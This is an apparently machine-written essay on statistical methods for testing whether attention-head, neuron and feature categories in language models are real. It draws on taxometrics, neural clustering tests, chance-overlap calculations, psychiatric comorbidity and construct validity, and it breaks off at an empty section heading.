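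MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut", needs two measures. The researcher sorts the cases by the first measure, makes a cut near the bottom, and subtracts the second measure's average among cases below the cut from its average among cases above it. The researcher then moves the cut up and repeats the calculation.

For example, among 100 heads, the 80 with the lowest prefix-matching scores might all have a copying score of 0.1, while the other 20 all have a copying score of 0.8.

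| Heads below the cut | Average copying score below | Average copying score above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The difference is greatest when the cut is at the boundary between the groups. Real groups overlap, so the peak would be lower and rounder. Without groups, the curve is usually dish-shaped. If the two measures follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the difference is 0.80 standard deviations for a cut in the middle and 1.21 for a cut two standard deviations from the middle.

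MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance", needs three measures. *Taxometrics* (Ruscio, 2015) illustrates it with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. The researcher sorts everyone by height, divides them into ten bands, and calculates the covariance between the other two measures within each band.

The shortest band contains mostly women, among whom pitch and sensitivity are unrelated in this example. The tallest band contains mostly men, and the same is true of them. The middle bands mix the two. Women tend to score higher on both measures, so the mixture creates a covariance that neither group has by itself. If a proportion $p$ of a band are women, and the groups' averages differ by $d_y$ on one measure and $d_z$ on the other, the covariance is

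$$\mathrm{cov}(y,z) = p(1-p)\,d_y\,d_z$$

The covariance is greatest when $p$ is one half. If the averages differ by two units on both measures, the covariance is 1.0 in an evenly mixed band and 0.36 in a band with 10% women. A graph of the covariance against height therefore peaks where the groups are evenly mixed. Without groups, the graph should be roughly flat.

The peak moves to the right if the higher-scoring group is small, because only the highest bands contain an even mixture. If the group is very small, the curve rises to the end. Skewed measures can produce the same rising curve without any groups, because scores in a long tail are more spread out and the covariance between them can also rise towards the top. Someone who knew only the textbook curves and applied MAXCOV to long-tailed head scores could easily mistake the tail for a category.

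### The comparison curve fit index

Researchers used to judge taxometric curves by eye. In 2007, Ruscio and colleagues introduced a method that compares the real curve with curves from two kinds of artificial data, one with two groups and one with none. Both kinds copy the sample size, the distribution of each measure and the correlations between measures, so a long tail in the real data appears in both.

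The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) measures which kind of artificial data produces the more similar curve. If $F_{dim}$ is the typical distance between the real curve and the curve for data without groups, and $F_{cat}$ is the distance from the curve for data with two groups, then

$$\text{CCFI} = \frac{F_{dim}}{F_{dim}+F_{cat}}$$

A CCFI near 0 favours a continuum, and one near 1 favours two groups. Researchers often treat values from 0.45 to 0.55 as ambiguous. Ruscio and Wang demonstrate the method on 600 artificial cases, a quarter of which form a separate group. The CCFI averaged 0.89 across three procedures, correctly favouring two groups, but the method estimated that the smaller group made up 32% of cases instead of 25%.

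The index compares only two possibilities. In simulations, data with three groups also tended to come out as categorical, so a high value doesn't mean that there are exactly two groups.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 CCFI findings from 183 articles on mental disorders, personality and other differences between people. About 76% of the findings favoured a continuum, 17% favoured groups, and 8% were ambiguous. None of the 17 areas of research gave clear overall support for groups. The average CCFI was 0.42 for mental disorders and 0.36 for normal psychological differences, and the gap was not statistically significant.

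A few conditions, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder, did look like separate groups in more than one study. Most of these results had only one replication. Biological sex also came out as categorical, as it should if the method works.

The average CCFI was almost the same in studies of patients (0.40) and studies of the general public (0.41). This counts against the objection that the studies missed disorders that affect few people. If they had, studies of patients should have found groups more often, since more of the participants would have had the disorder.

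The older studies, which lacked matched artificial data, reached very different conclusions, with 58% of findings that did not use the CCFI favouring groups. The contrast is greatest for schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia that Meehl had thought formed a distinct category. His view was supported by 29 of the 33 findings that did not use the index, but only one of the 11 that did. Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of the older categories were spurious. Researchers could easily find spurious categories of attention heads in the same way if they test skewed scores against a null model that isn't skewed.

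### Angles between neighbouring neurons

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the neurons in a brain area fall into functional types or each respond to their own mixture of things. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) designed new tests for this question, applied them to neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats, and did not find categories.

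One test is the projection angle index of response similarity (PAIRS). The researcher lists each neuron's average activity at each moment in each type of trial, then uses principal component analysis to reduce the list to a few numbers that preserve most of the variation. These numbers define a direction in space. The researcher calculates the average angle between each neuron's direction and those of its $k$ nearest neighbours, then takes the median over all neurons. If the neurons come in types, most have neighbours pointing in almost the same direction, so the median is small.

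The researcher does the same with random data and compares the medians:

$$\text{PAIRS} = \frac{\theta_{random}-\theta_{data}}{\theta_{random}}$$

A value of 0 means that the neurons are no more clustered than the random data. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports values of 0.67 to 0.70 for 2,380 neurons in a different brain area. The result barely changed as $k$ varied from 2 to 39.

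The choice of random data strongly affects the result. If a cloud of points is long and thin, most points lie in one of two opposite directions from the centre, so the angles between neighbours are small even without groups. The orbitofrontal study drew its random data from plain normal variables, so some of the clustering it found may reflect the shape of the cloud. However, the study used PAIRS only to check a result from another method.

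A modified version called ePAIRS draws the random data from a normal distribution with the same variance structure as the neurons. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) used ePAIRS to argue that neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex come in types. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice* also found clusters in part of this area. The number of clusters, five, was based on the gap statistic, which measures how much each extra cluster improves the fit compared with data from a null distribution. These results are compatible with those of Raposo and colleagues because the two brain areas could be organised differently.

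Both angle tests ignore how strongly a neuron responds. If applied to attention heads, they would treat a weak induction head and a strong one as identical when their scores had the same proportions. They could therefore show that heads specialise in distinct ways, but not that a gap separates induction heads from heads that do hardly any induction.

### Clusters in the mouse cortex

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to 43 regions of the mouse cortex, using recordings of 13,733 neurons made while mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. They estimated how strongly each neuron's activity depended on each of eight variables, such as the side on which the image appeared, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers.

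They then ran k-means in each region with at least 50 suitable neurons and compared the silhouette score with scores from data drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. They excluded clusters that came mostly from a single recording session, because those clusters could have reflected one mouse or one electrode.

Only three regions were significantly more clustered than the null, all in primary sensory areas, one each for vision, hearing and touch. Clustering tended to weaken from sensory to cognitive regions, with a correlation of −0.63 between clustering and a region's place in that order.

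In one prefrontal region, the silhouette score was no higher for the real neurons than for the artificial neurons from the null model, although k-means had seemed to find one group for whisker movement and another for the image's side and the mouse's choice. Even in the primary visual area, which passed the test, some of the apparent clusters also appeared in the artificial data.

Posani and colleagues pooled the neurons from all the regions that had failed the clustering test and found that the combined population was clustered. Neurons in different regions do somewhat different things, so pooling regions can produce groups that no single region has. Researchers who claim that neurons fall into types therefore have to state which population they mean.

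The results come from one simple task, and neurons that look alike in it might differ in another. Earlier studies may have found more specialists because of how they recorded neurons. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, one of the researchers, argues that a single electrode can miss quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. Interpretability researchers who study only the highest-scoring heads could make a similar mistake, since leaving out heads with middling scores can make a continuum look like separate groups.

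### Training a model to find cell types

Some models of the mouse visual cortex are neural networks that predict how real neurons respond to images. Each neuron gets its own list of weights, called an embedding, and neurons with similar embeddings should have similar functions. In earlier models, the embeddings did not form well-separated clusters. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) ask whether this was because the neurons have no clear types or because the models were inadequate.

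Nellen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for arranging the embeddings in clusters. They reasoned that if cell types exist, this should improve the model's predictions, the structure of its embeddings, or the consistency of its clusters. To measure consistency, they trained the model from several random starting points and compared the resulting clusterings using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two clusterings agree about whether a pair of neurons belongs together. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for chance agreement.

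The clusters became more consistent, and the predictions stayed about as good. Consistency also improved in primates and in the retina, where functional cell types are well established.

This is weaker evidence for cell types in the visual cortex than it may seem. The new objective pulls the embeddings into clusters, so their separation afterwards is little evidence that the neurons form separate groups. Consistency isn't proof either, because k-means will cut a long, even line of points in nearly the same place every time, giving an index close to 1 even though there are no groups. A useful control would be to train the same model on simulated neurons that vary continuously but otherwise resemble the real ones, and see whether its clusters are just as consistent.

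### Applying the tests to heads, neurons and features

Taxometric methods need more data than most models have heads. The recommendations in Ruscio and Wang's chapter cause several problems:

| Recommendation | Problem for attention heads |
|---|---|
| At least 300 cases | GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, although Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 |
| At least 50 cases in the smaller group, making up at least 10% of the total | The top 2% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B is about 20 heads |
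| Groups at least 1.25 standard deviations apart on each measure | The score that defines the category will probably pass, but other measures may not |
| Correlations of no more than 0.30 within each group | Two versions of the prefix-matching test would almost certainly fail |

Data that are especially good in one respect can make up for a shortfall in another. Pooling several models also helps. In the five Pythia models that Makou and colleagues studied, about 100 of the 1,088 heads had the standard induction pattern, close to the recommended 10%. But pooling can create false groups if the models differ, just as combining patients with healthy volunteers can make a continuous trait look categorical.

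Heads in early and late layers do different things on average, so a test on all of a model's heads may find groups that reflect layers instead of functional types. Subtracting each layer's average from its heads' scores removes part of this difference. Testing each layer separately would control for it better, but GPT-2 small has only 12 heads per layer, which leaves little data for each test.

The null model should have the same long tails as the real scores, which a normal distribution does not. A researcher can build one in four steps:

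1. For each measure, rank the heads and replace each score with the value that a head of that rank would have in a normal distribution.
2. Calculate the correlations between these new values.
3. Draw artificial heads from a multivariate normal distribution with the same correlations.
4. For each measure, rank the artificial heads and give each one the real score of the same rank.

Each measure then keeps exactly its original distribution, and the correlations between measures stay roughly the same. This null also copies any gap in a single measure, so it can't detect such a gap, but it does test whether the measures combine to form groups. Hartigan's dip test can be used to look for a gap in one measure by comparing the scores with the closest single-peaked distribution.

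The researcher can also estimate how small a group the test could detect by adding artificial heads with a known separation to the null data and running the whole procedure on them. If the test usually misses a group of 20 heads, a negative result is only weak evidence against a category of that size.

Most models have enough neurons for most of these tests; GPT-2 small, for example, has 36,864. But in a sample that large, even a trivial departure from the null hypothesis will be statistically significant, so a study should also report how large the departure is.

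Sparse autoencoder features need a different null model because the autoencoder's training affects how the features are arranged. A large dictionary can split one feature into several that point in almost the same direction, and a test based on angles could mistake these for a functional type. Random directions with the same covariance would not reproduce this splitting. A fairer comparison would be to train a second autoencoder, with the same settings, on artificial activations that have the same mean and covariance as the model's but no groups. If its features were just as clustered, the original clusters would probably come from the autoencoder.

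## Measuring overlap between categories and finding its cause

Two categories of attention heads often have members in common. To interpret the overlap, researchers need to know how many heads the categories would share by chance. Without that number, they can't safely treat a small overlap as proof that the categories are distinct, or a large one as a sign that they are the same, though they tend to do both. Even an overlap that differs from chance may come from the definitions of the categories or the text used to test the heads, rather than from the heads themselves.

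### How much overlap chance predicts

Suppose a model has $N$ heads, and two categories contain $a$ and $b$ of them. If belonging to one category has no bearing on belonging to the other, the expected number of shared heads is

$$E = \frac{ab}{N}$$

and the probability that they share none is

$$P(0) = \binom{N-a}{b} \Big/ \binom{N}{b}$$

If two unrelated categories each contain 20 of a model's 1,024 heads, they will share 0.4 heads on average, and the probability that they share none is 0.67. Finding no overlap is therefore almost no evidence that the categories are separate. Each category would need about 54 heads for that probability to fall to 0.05.

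Looking only at the heads that appear on at least one list is also misleading. If two scores are unrelated and each list contains the top 2% of heads, about 99% of the listed heads will be on just one list. This apparent specialization results from choosing short lists.

An overlap can also be small but well above chance. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-70B answers questions such as which item in a list is a fruit. At the end of the prompt, some heads attend to the item that fits. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. In these heads, the query represents the criterion ("is a fruit") and the keys represent what the items are. The researchers copied queries from one prompt into another with a different list and criterion. They searched for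 a small set of heads for which this made the model pick the item that met the first prompt's criterion. They found a set of 79, which they called filter heads.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also picked out the top 79 function vector (FV) heads in the same model, and seven of these were also filter heads. The model has 5,120 heads, so random selection would give only 1.2 shared heads on average, and would give seven or more less than once in 3,000 tries. They call this result a "clean separation", and most filter heads are not FV heads, but a filter head is about six times as likely to be an FV head as a head picked at random. Transferring queries between prompts, which doesn't depend on counting shared heads, gives better evidence that the two types do different jobs.

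*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* raises the same problem. It compares retrieval heads with "retrieval-transition heads", which attend to a word in one language while the model writes its translation in another. The paper calls the overlap between the top heads of each type minimal. But for English output in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads, the overlap is many times larger than expected by chance.

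| Categories | Heads on each list | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and FV heads | 79 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Filter and concept induction heads | 79 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Retrieval and retrieval-transition heads | 15 | 2 | 0.3 |
| The same | 25 | 10 | 0.8 |
| The same | 50 | 26 | 3.2 |
| The same | 100 | 63 | 12.8 |

The last four rows also show why a percentage alone is a poor summary. The proportion of shared heads rises steadily from 13% to 63% as the lists get longer, but the ratio to chance peaks at about 13 for the lists of 25. A paper could therefore make the overlap look small or large by choosing a different list length.

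### Allowing for layers

The formula assumes that any head could belong to either category, but many types of head are concentrated in certain layers. Filter heads and FV heads both cluster in the middle layers of Llama-70B, and nearly all of the 40 filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues list individually are in layers 28 to 39. Two categories concentrated in the same layers will share more heads than $ab/N$ even if nothing else connects them.

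A better null model keeps the number of members in each layer fixed. If layer $l$ has $H$ heads, of which $a_l$ belong to one category and $b_l$ to the other, the expected overlap is

$$E_{\text{layer}} = \sum_l \frac{a_l b_l}{H}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that filter heads and FV heads were both spread evenly across the same 20 of the 80 layers. We would then expect 4.9 shared heads by chance instead of 1.2, and would see seven or more about one time in five, so the overlap would need no further explanation. The actual expected number depends on how many FV heads each layer contains, but location could account for much of the overlap.

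A researcher can estimate the probability of an overlap, as well as the expected number of shared heads, by shuffling the labels among the heads within each layer, counting the shared heads, and repeating this a few thousand times. Shuffling within layers can also lower the expected number. If one type is mostly in early layers and the other mostly in late ones, they would share very few heads by chance, so an overlap of two or three might be remarkable.

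Both nulls are worth reporting, because the simple one tests whether the categories are related at all, while the layered one tests whether they are related beyond being in the same layers. Sharing layers may itself be part of the relationship, for example if both functions need information that only becomes available halfway through the model.

### Induction heads and FV heads in 12 models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) made the most thorough comparison so far of induction heads and function vector (FV) heads. They used 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed induction scores on 1,000 repeated sequences of 50 random tokens, and FV scores with the patching test that Todd and colleagues developed. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score.

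In seven of the 12 models, no head was on both the induction list and the FV list. In the other five, the lists shared 5% to 15% of their heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that induction heads and FV heads are mostly distinct, which accurately describes the lists. But the lists are very short, ranging from about one head in the smallest model to 24 in GPT-2 XL, which has the most heads. If the two scores were unrelated, about ten of the 12 models would have no overlap. Only seven had none, which suggests that the two types share slightly more heads than unrelated categories would.

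A second comparison supports the same conclusion more clearly. In most of the models, the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were in about the same range for FV score. If the scores were unrelated, both groups should have averaged about the 50th percentile. In a model with 1,024 heads, this range corresponds to ranks of roughly 50 to 100, which are below the cut-off at 20. The lists hardly overlap because the typical FV head narrowly misses the induction list.

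Yin and Steinhardt chose percentiles over an ordinary correlation across all heads because most heads score low on both measures. These inactive heads could dominate a correlation, which would then show little about the heads of interest. But when scores are heavily skewed, a head at the 92nd percentile may still score close to zero, so it is useful to plot the raw scores too, as they did.

### Ablation with exclusion

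The relationship between the two scores matters because researchers had credited induction heads with few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Earlier studies had found that removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. If many of those heads also had high FV scores, removing the FV heads among them might have caused the drop.

Yin and Steinhardt first repeated the usual experiment, ranking the heads on each score, replacing the outputs of the top 1% to 20% with average outputs, and measuring accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn lowered it more than removing random heads. The effects of removing FV heads and induction heads grew more alike as they removed more heads, as expected, since longer lists share more members. Even two unrelated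 lists, each containing 20% of the heads, would on average have a fifth of their members in common.

They then repeated the experiment but left the overlapping heads in place. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score and removed the next one on the induction list instead. When removing FV heads, they skipped the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did no more damage than removing random heads, while removing FV heads still caused a large loss. The earlier studies had apparently attributed to induction heads in general an effect that came from a few heads with high scores on both measures.

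Exclusion drops only the extreme cases from the list. Most of the FV heads left on it would still have had fairly high induction scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate FV heads that do no induction. But removing heads with even higher induction scores had done little harm, so induction is unlikely to explain the loss. Exclusion also can't show which function made a head with high scores on both measures important, because removing a head removes everything it does.

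The result also depends on how one measures in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions early and late in a text. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing FV heads in the models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. The earlier conclusion was therefore reasonable for the models and measure it was based on, but it did not hold for few-shot learning in larger models.

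When Elhelo and Geva checked whether removing the heads for one relation damaged other tasks, they limited overlap by using only tasks that shared less than 15% of those heads. This is a fair way to test specificity, but tasks that share more heads would probably suffer more, so the published figures shouldn't be taken as typical of all the model's other abilities.

### Five causes of overlap

Two categories could share more heads than chance predicts for at least five reasons, and more than one can apply to the same pair.

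| Cause | How it produces overlap | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping definitions | Both scores give credit for the same behaviour | Recompute each score without the cases that count towards both |
| Traits correlated in the data | Two different behaviours usually coincide in ordinary text | Write inputs in which the two behaviours come apart |
| Several jobs | The component does unrelated things in different contexts | Look for separate clusters in the component's activations, and ablate it in one context at a time |
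| A unit that is too coarse | Different parts of the component do different jobs | Repeat the analysis on features or subspaces and see whether the overlap disappears |
| Nesting | One category is a subtype of the other | Calculate what share of each category lies inside the other |

**Overlapping definitions.** The scores for retrieval heads and retrieval-transition heads have almost the same formula. Each counts how often a head's strongest attention falls on the right word in the planted sentence. For retrieval heads, the right word is the one the model is writing, and for retrieval-transition heads, it is that word's equivalent in another language. A name like "San Francisco" is the same in English and German, so a head that only copies text would score on both.

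The figures in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* allow a rough check of whether shared spelling causes the overlap. With English source text and German output, the top 25 lists shared eight heads. With Chinese source text and English output, they shared ten, even though few words look the same in those two languages. Shared spelling is therefore probably not the main cause. Rescoring the heads without words that are identical in both languages would test this directly.

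Categories can overlap because the traits that define them are correlated in the data. In the BERT models that Pande and colleagues studied, between 42.1% and 88.8% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, depending on the task, with a mean of 70.9%. Syntactic heads are defined by grammar and local heads by distance, but grammatically related words are often next to each other. Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to this, and they report correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 between the syntactic and local scores.

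A head can even be labeled syntactic without responding to grammar. For example, a head might always spread its attention evenly over the five tokens in the local sieve, in inputs of 30 tokens. Each of the five then gets 0.2 of its attention, six times the average of 1/30 per token. If each word has one grammatical partner, and that partner is among the five tokens 60% of the time, the head's average sieve bias for syntax is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is above the threshold of 3, so the head counts as syntactic.

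The types of syntactic head fit this explanation. Heads that link subjects to verbs tended to overlap with heads that attend to the next tokens, and heads for direct objects tended to overlap with heads that attend to the previous tokens. In English the verb usually comes after its subject and before its object, so on ordinary text both syntactic and local heads would produce the correlation between the scores. To tell them apart, a researcher could use sentences such as "The keys on the table in the hall are missing", where six words separate the subject from its verb. A syntactic head should attend from "keys" to "are", while a local head should stay near "keys".

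Pande and colleagues also found that delimiter heads overlapped with every other type. An average of 73.4% of heads had the delimiter role, or about 106 of BERT's 144. Any category with more than 38 heads must then include some delimiter heads, and a random set of heads would contain 73.4% delimiter heads on average. The delimiter role is so common that this overlap needs no other explanation.

### Heads with several jobs

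Some heads do several unrelated things. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2023 study in which Janiak and colleagues examined one head in a four-layer transformer. The head acted as an induction head in some contexts and attended to the immediately preceding tokens in others. A score computed only on repeated random tokens would have detected only the first function.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also linked the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

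Two results suggest that the head handles years and long words separately, although in both cases it attends to the earlier part of something the tokenizer has split. Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for strongly attended pairs of tokens and plotted them using principal component analysis. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Among years, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, whereas a general rule for split words would also cover 1987 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits in the same way.

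As Luger and colleagues say, the plots are only a first check, because activations can differ without affecting attention. As a stricter test, they propose building three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking whether their combined output matches the original head's. Nobody has yet done this for the line-width head.

Luger and colleagues think another head in the same model probably has a single function, although it takes part in several tasks. They examined only a handful of examples, though, and don't have a precise description of the function to test. Researchers knew the head for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. On other text, it helped classify sentiment and follow a dialogue, and completely different features were active in each case. But its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. Features for relevant content in different settings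 pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, yet the head's key weights mapped them close together. The head seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, regardless of the task. Naming heads after tasks would put this one in three categories, which would then overlap.

The weights can reveal multiple jobs too. When Elhelo and Geva sorted their 20 relations into four broad categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation), many heads fell into more than one. The percentages are of heads that implemented at least one relation:

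| Model | Heads in more than one category |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | 11% |

Kadem and Zheng write that polysemanticity seems to increase with scale, because larger models pack more functions into each head, but they cite no evidence for this. Elhelo and Geva's figures show the opposite trend, but they don't settle the question. A fixed list of functions can show that a head has at least two jobs but not that it has only one, and a larger model may use its heads for many things outside the 20 relations. The Llama models also share weights between heads, and Elhelo and Geva used a looser scoring rule for them because of their larger vocabulary.

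### When a head is too coarse a unit

If a head has several jobs, it may be possible to divide it into parts that have one each. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer. Each resulting feature is a direction $d_i$ made up of one slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$. The length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature:

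$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the researchers read the ten features with the highest values of $h_{i,k}$ and judged whether those features had anything in common. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

That figure may be somewhat too high. The ten features are the ones to which a head contributes the largest share, so a rarely active feature counts as much as one that is always active. People also judged which features were related, and the answer selection head shows how easily one function can look like several unrelated ones. Still, even a much lower figure would mean that most of the overlap between head categories in GPT-2 small could come from treating each head as a single unit.

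Features can be too fine a unit, just as heads can be too coarse. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a particular token. One was active on the second "black" in a text that had already mentioned a "blackboard", and it promoted "board". Together these features seem to perform one function, which the autoencoder has split by token. Luger and colleagues explain that each feature in this kind of autoencoder writes in only one direction, whereas being able to copy any token requires many directions. Two categories might therefore stop overlapping at the feature level only because the autoencoder has split one function into several features.

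An intermediate option is to look for subspaces within a head. Sen Sharma and colleagues split the matrix that compares queries with keys into simple components and searched for those that carried the filtering criterion. Transferring only the selected components of the filter heads made the model pick the intended item 77% of the time, compared with 82% when they transferred the heads' whole queries. The criterion evidently occupies only part of each head. The same analysis could show whether filtering and carrying the task use different parts of the seven heads that are both filter heads and FV heads. If they do, the overlap results from treating the whole head as the unit.

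Attention heads are in one respect easier to divide than neurons, because a head can write in many directions and later layers could in principle read each of its jobs separately. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers can distinguish its meanings only by using the activations of other neurons. A single job can also be spread over several heads. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which allow for this by giving each feature its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns.

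Measuring the share of each category that lies inside the other can reveal a subtype that a single measure of overlap obscures. Suppose that all 20 heads in one category also belong to another category of 200. The Jaccard index is only 0.10, which suggests a weak relationship, but the large category contains 100% of the small one, and these shared heads make up only 10% of the large one. In a model with 1,024 heads, chance alone would produce about four shared heads rather than 20.

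Kissane and colleagues describe a possible subtype of induction heads that mainly respond when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage. Other induction heads need only a short match. A good test is to repeat a single token in a new context. If the long-match heads are a true subtype, they should respond weakly to this but still pass the standard induction test, in which long stretches repeat. An imbalance between the two percentages is not enough to establish a subtype, because a strict cut-off on any score always selects a subset of what a looser one selects.

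### Comorbidity in psychiatry

Comorbidity, the overlap between psychiatric diagnoses, is very common. In an American survey that Ronald Kessler and colleagues published in 2005, about 45% of people who had met the criteria for a mental disorder in the past year had met the criteria for at least two. Psychiatrists disagree about whether patients really have several disorders at once or whether the overlap comes from how the diagnostic manual defines the disorders.

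Mario Maj, an Italian psychiatrist, argued in 2005 that much of the co-occurrence of psychiatric diagnoses may come from the DSM, the manual that defines them. A patient with two diagnoses may have one complicated illness that the manual splits into two. The criteria for different diagnoses also overlap. Tiredness, poor concentration and disturbed sleep all count towards major depression and are also among the six symptoms listed for generalized anxiety disorder. A depressed patient with all three already has enough symptoms from that list, and mainly needs prolonged, excessive worry to qualify for the second diagnosis.

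Twin studies also suggest that the overlap is in the patients. Kenneth Kendler and colleagues found that largely the same genes influence the risk of major depression and generalized anxiety. Another view, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, is that symptoms cause one another. Worry keeps a person awake, lack of sleep makes them tired, and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, so one disorder can lead to the other without a common cause.

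Rules about who may receive two diagnoses also affect how much overlap researchers measure. DSM-III often ruled out diagnosing one disorder if another could account for it. The 1987 revision dropped many of these rules, so more people could receive several diagnoses without any change in their symptoms. Researchers who give every head exactly one role, as Makou and colleagues did, follow a similar rule and will find no overlap even if some heads have several roles.

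The way researchers find patients can also inflate the overlap they measure. People with two disorders are more likely to seek help than people with one, so comorbidity is more common among clinic patients than in the population. A study of attention heads could overestimate overlap in the same way if it includes only heads with a large ablation effect, since heads with two functions may be more likely to have a large effect.

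Interpretability researchers are in a better position than psychiatrists to resolve such disputes because they can write the inputs they need, such as a sentence in which the subject is far from its verb. A psychiatrist can't give a patient worry without sleeplessness to see which diagnosis follows.

### Ways to describe heads that overlap

The clustering methods that numerical taxonomists usually used put each unit in one group at each level, so they can't represent a head that belongs to two. Nicholas Jardine and Robin Sibson developed an alternative, which they set out in *Mathematical Taxonomy* (1971). It works like this:

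1. Choose a distance, and link every pair of heads that are no further apart than that.
2. Find the largest groups in which every head has a link to every other.
3. If two groups share $k$ or more heads, merge them, and continue until no two groups do.

Any two of the final clusters share at most $k-1$ heads. In the earlier hypothetical example of counting one trait twice, head A had a high induction score, head C had a high FV score, and head B had both. B was at a distance of 0.35 from both A and C, which were 0.70 apart. With a cut-off of 0.4 and $k=2$, the method returns two clusters, {A, B} and {B, C}, which is a sensible description. With $k=1$, it allows no overlap and merges all three heads, as single linkage would.

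The drawback is that $k$ limits how many heads two clusters can share, regardless of the reason they share them. If two real categories had five heads in common, setting $k=2$ would merge them. The results can also be hard to read, because a few hundred heads may produce a very large number of overlapping clusters.

Mixed membership models instead give each unit a share in several groups. They are widely used to sort documents by topic, so a news article might be 70% politics and 30% sport. For a head like the one that handles years, long words and line breaks, each share could be the proportion of its strong attention that goes to that job. This describes the head well because it does one job at a time.

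Shares are less suitable for summarizing scores because they have to add up to one. A head that scores 0.8 for both induction and FV would get a share of 0.5 for each, but so would a head that scores 0.1 for both and does hardly any of either.

The simplest option is to publish each head's full profile of scores, with its percentile on each, and leave out the labels. This is probably the best choice when the scores vary continuously. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, a typical profile might put a head at the 99th percentile for the FV score and the 93rd for induction. A list of the top 2% on each score would include it only as an FV head, so readers would have no reason to suspect that removing it might also affect induction.

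## Testing a category by intervention

Ablation and activation patching show how a component affects a model's output. To test a category with them, a researcher must first decide what the category predicts, including which tasks its members should not affect. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out how to do this for tests of traits they could not observe directly, such as anxiety.

### Construct validity

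The obvious criterion for a pilot aptitude test is whether people who score well go on to pass flight training. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called a trait that has no adequate criterion a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports interpreting its scores as measurements of the construct.

The main example in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In the example, further studies find that the scores also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends (0.45) and with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking (0.55). The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career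 aims, which is evidence against the test measuring ambition.

These predictions come from a theory about anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs. The fewer connections a construct has, the vaguer its meaning. The nomological network for induction heads includes prefix matching, copying and reliance on a previous-token head. Some researchers added a connection to few-shot learning, but Yin and Steinhardt's ablation with exclusion undermined it in larger models, leaving the other connections in place.

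A failed prediction doesn't show whether the fault is in one of the two measures or in the construct itself. A successful prediction doesn't prove the construct, which is, in their words, "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

Cronbach and Meehl thought that retesting people after an experimental intervention was more powerful than retesting them after uncontrolled experiences. They cite Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He argued that the maze test was therefore a better measure of planning. A good ablation study likewise shows both what the damage affects and what it leaves intact.

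### The multitrait-multimethod table

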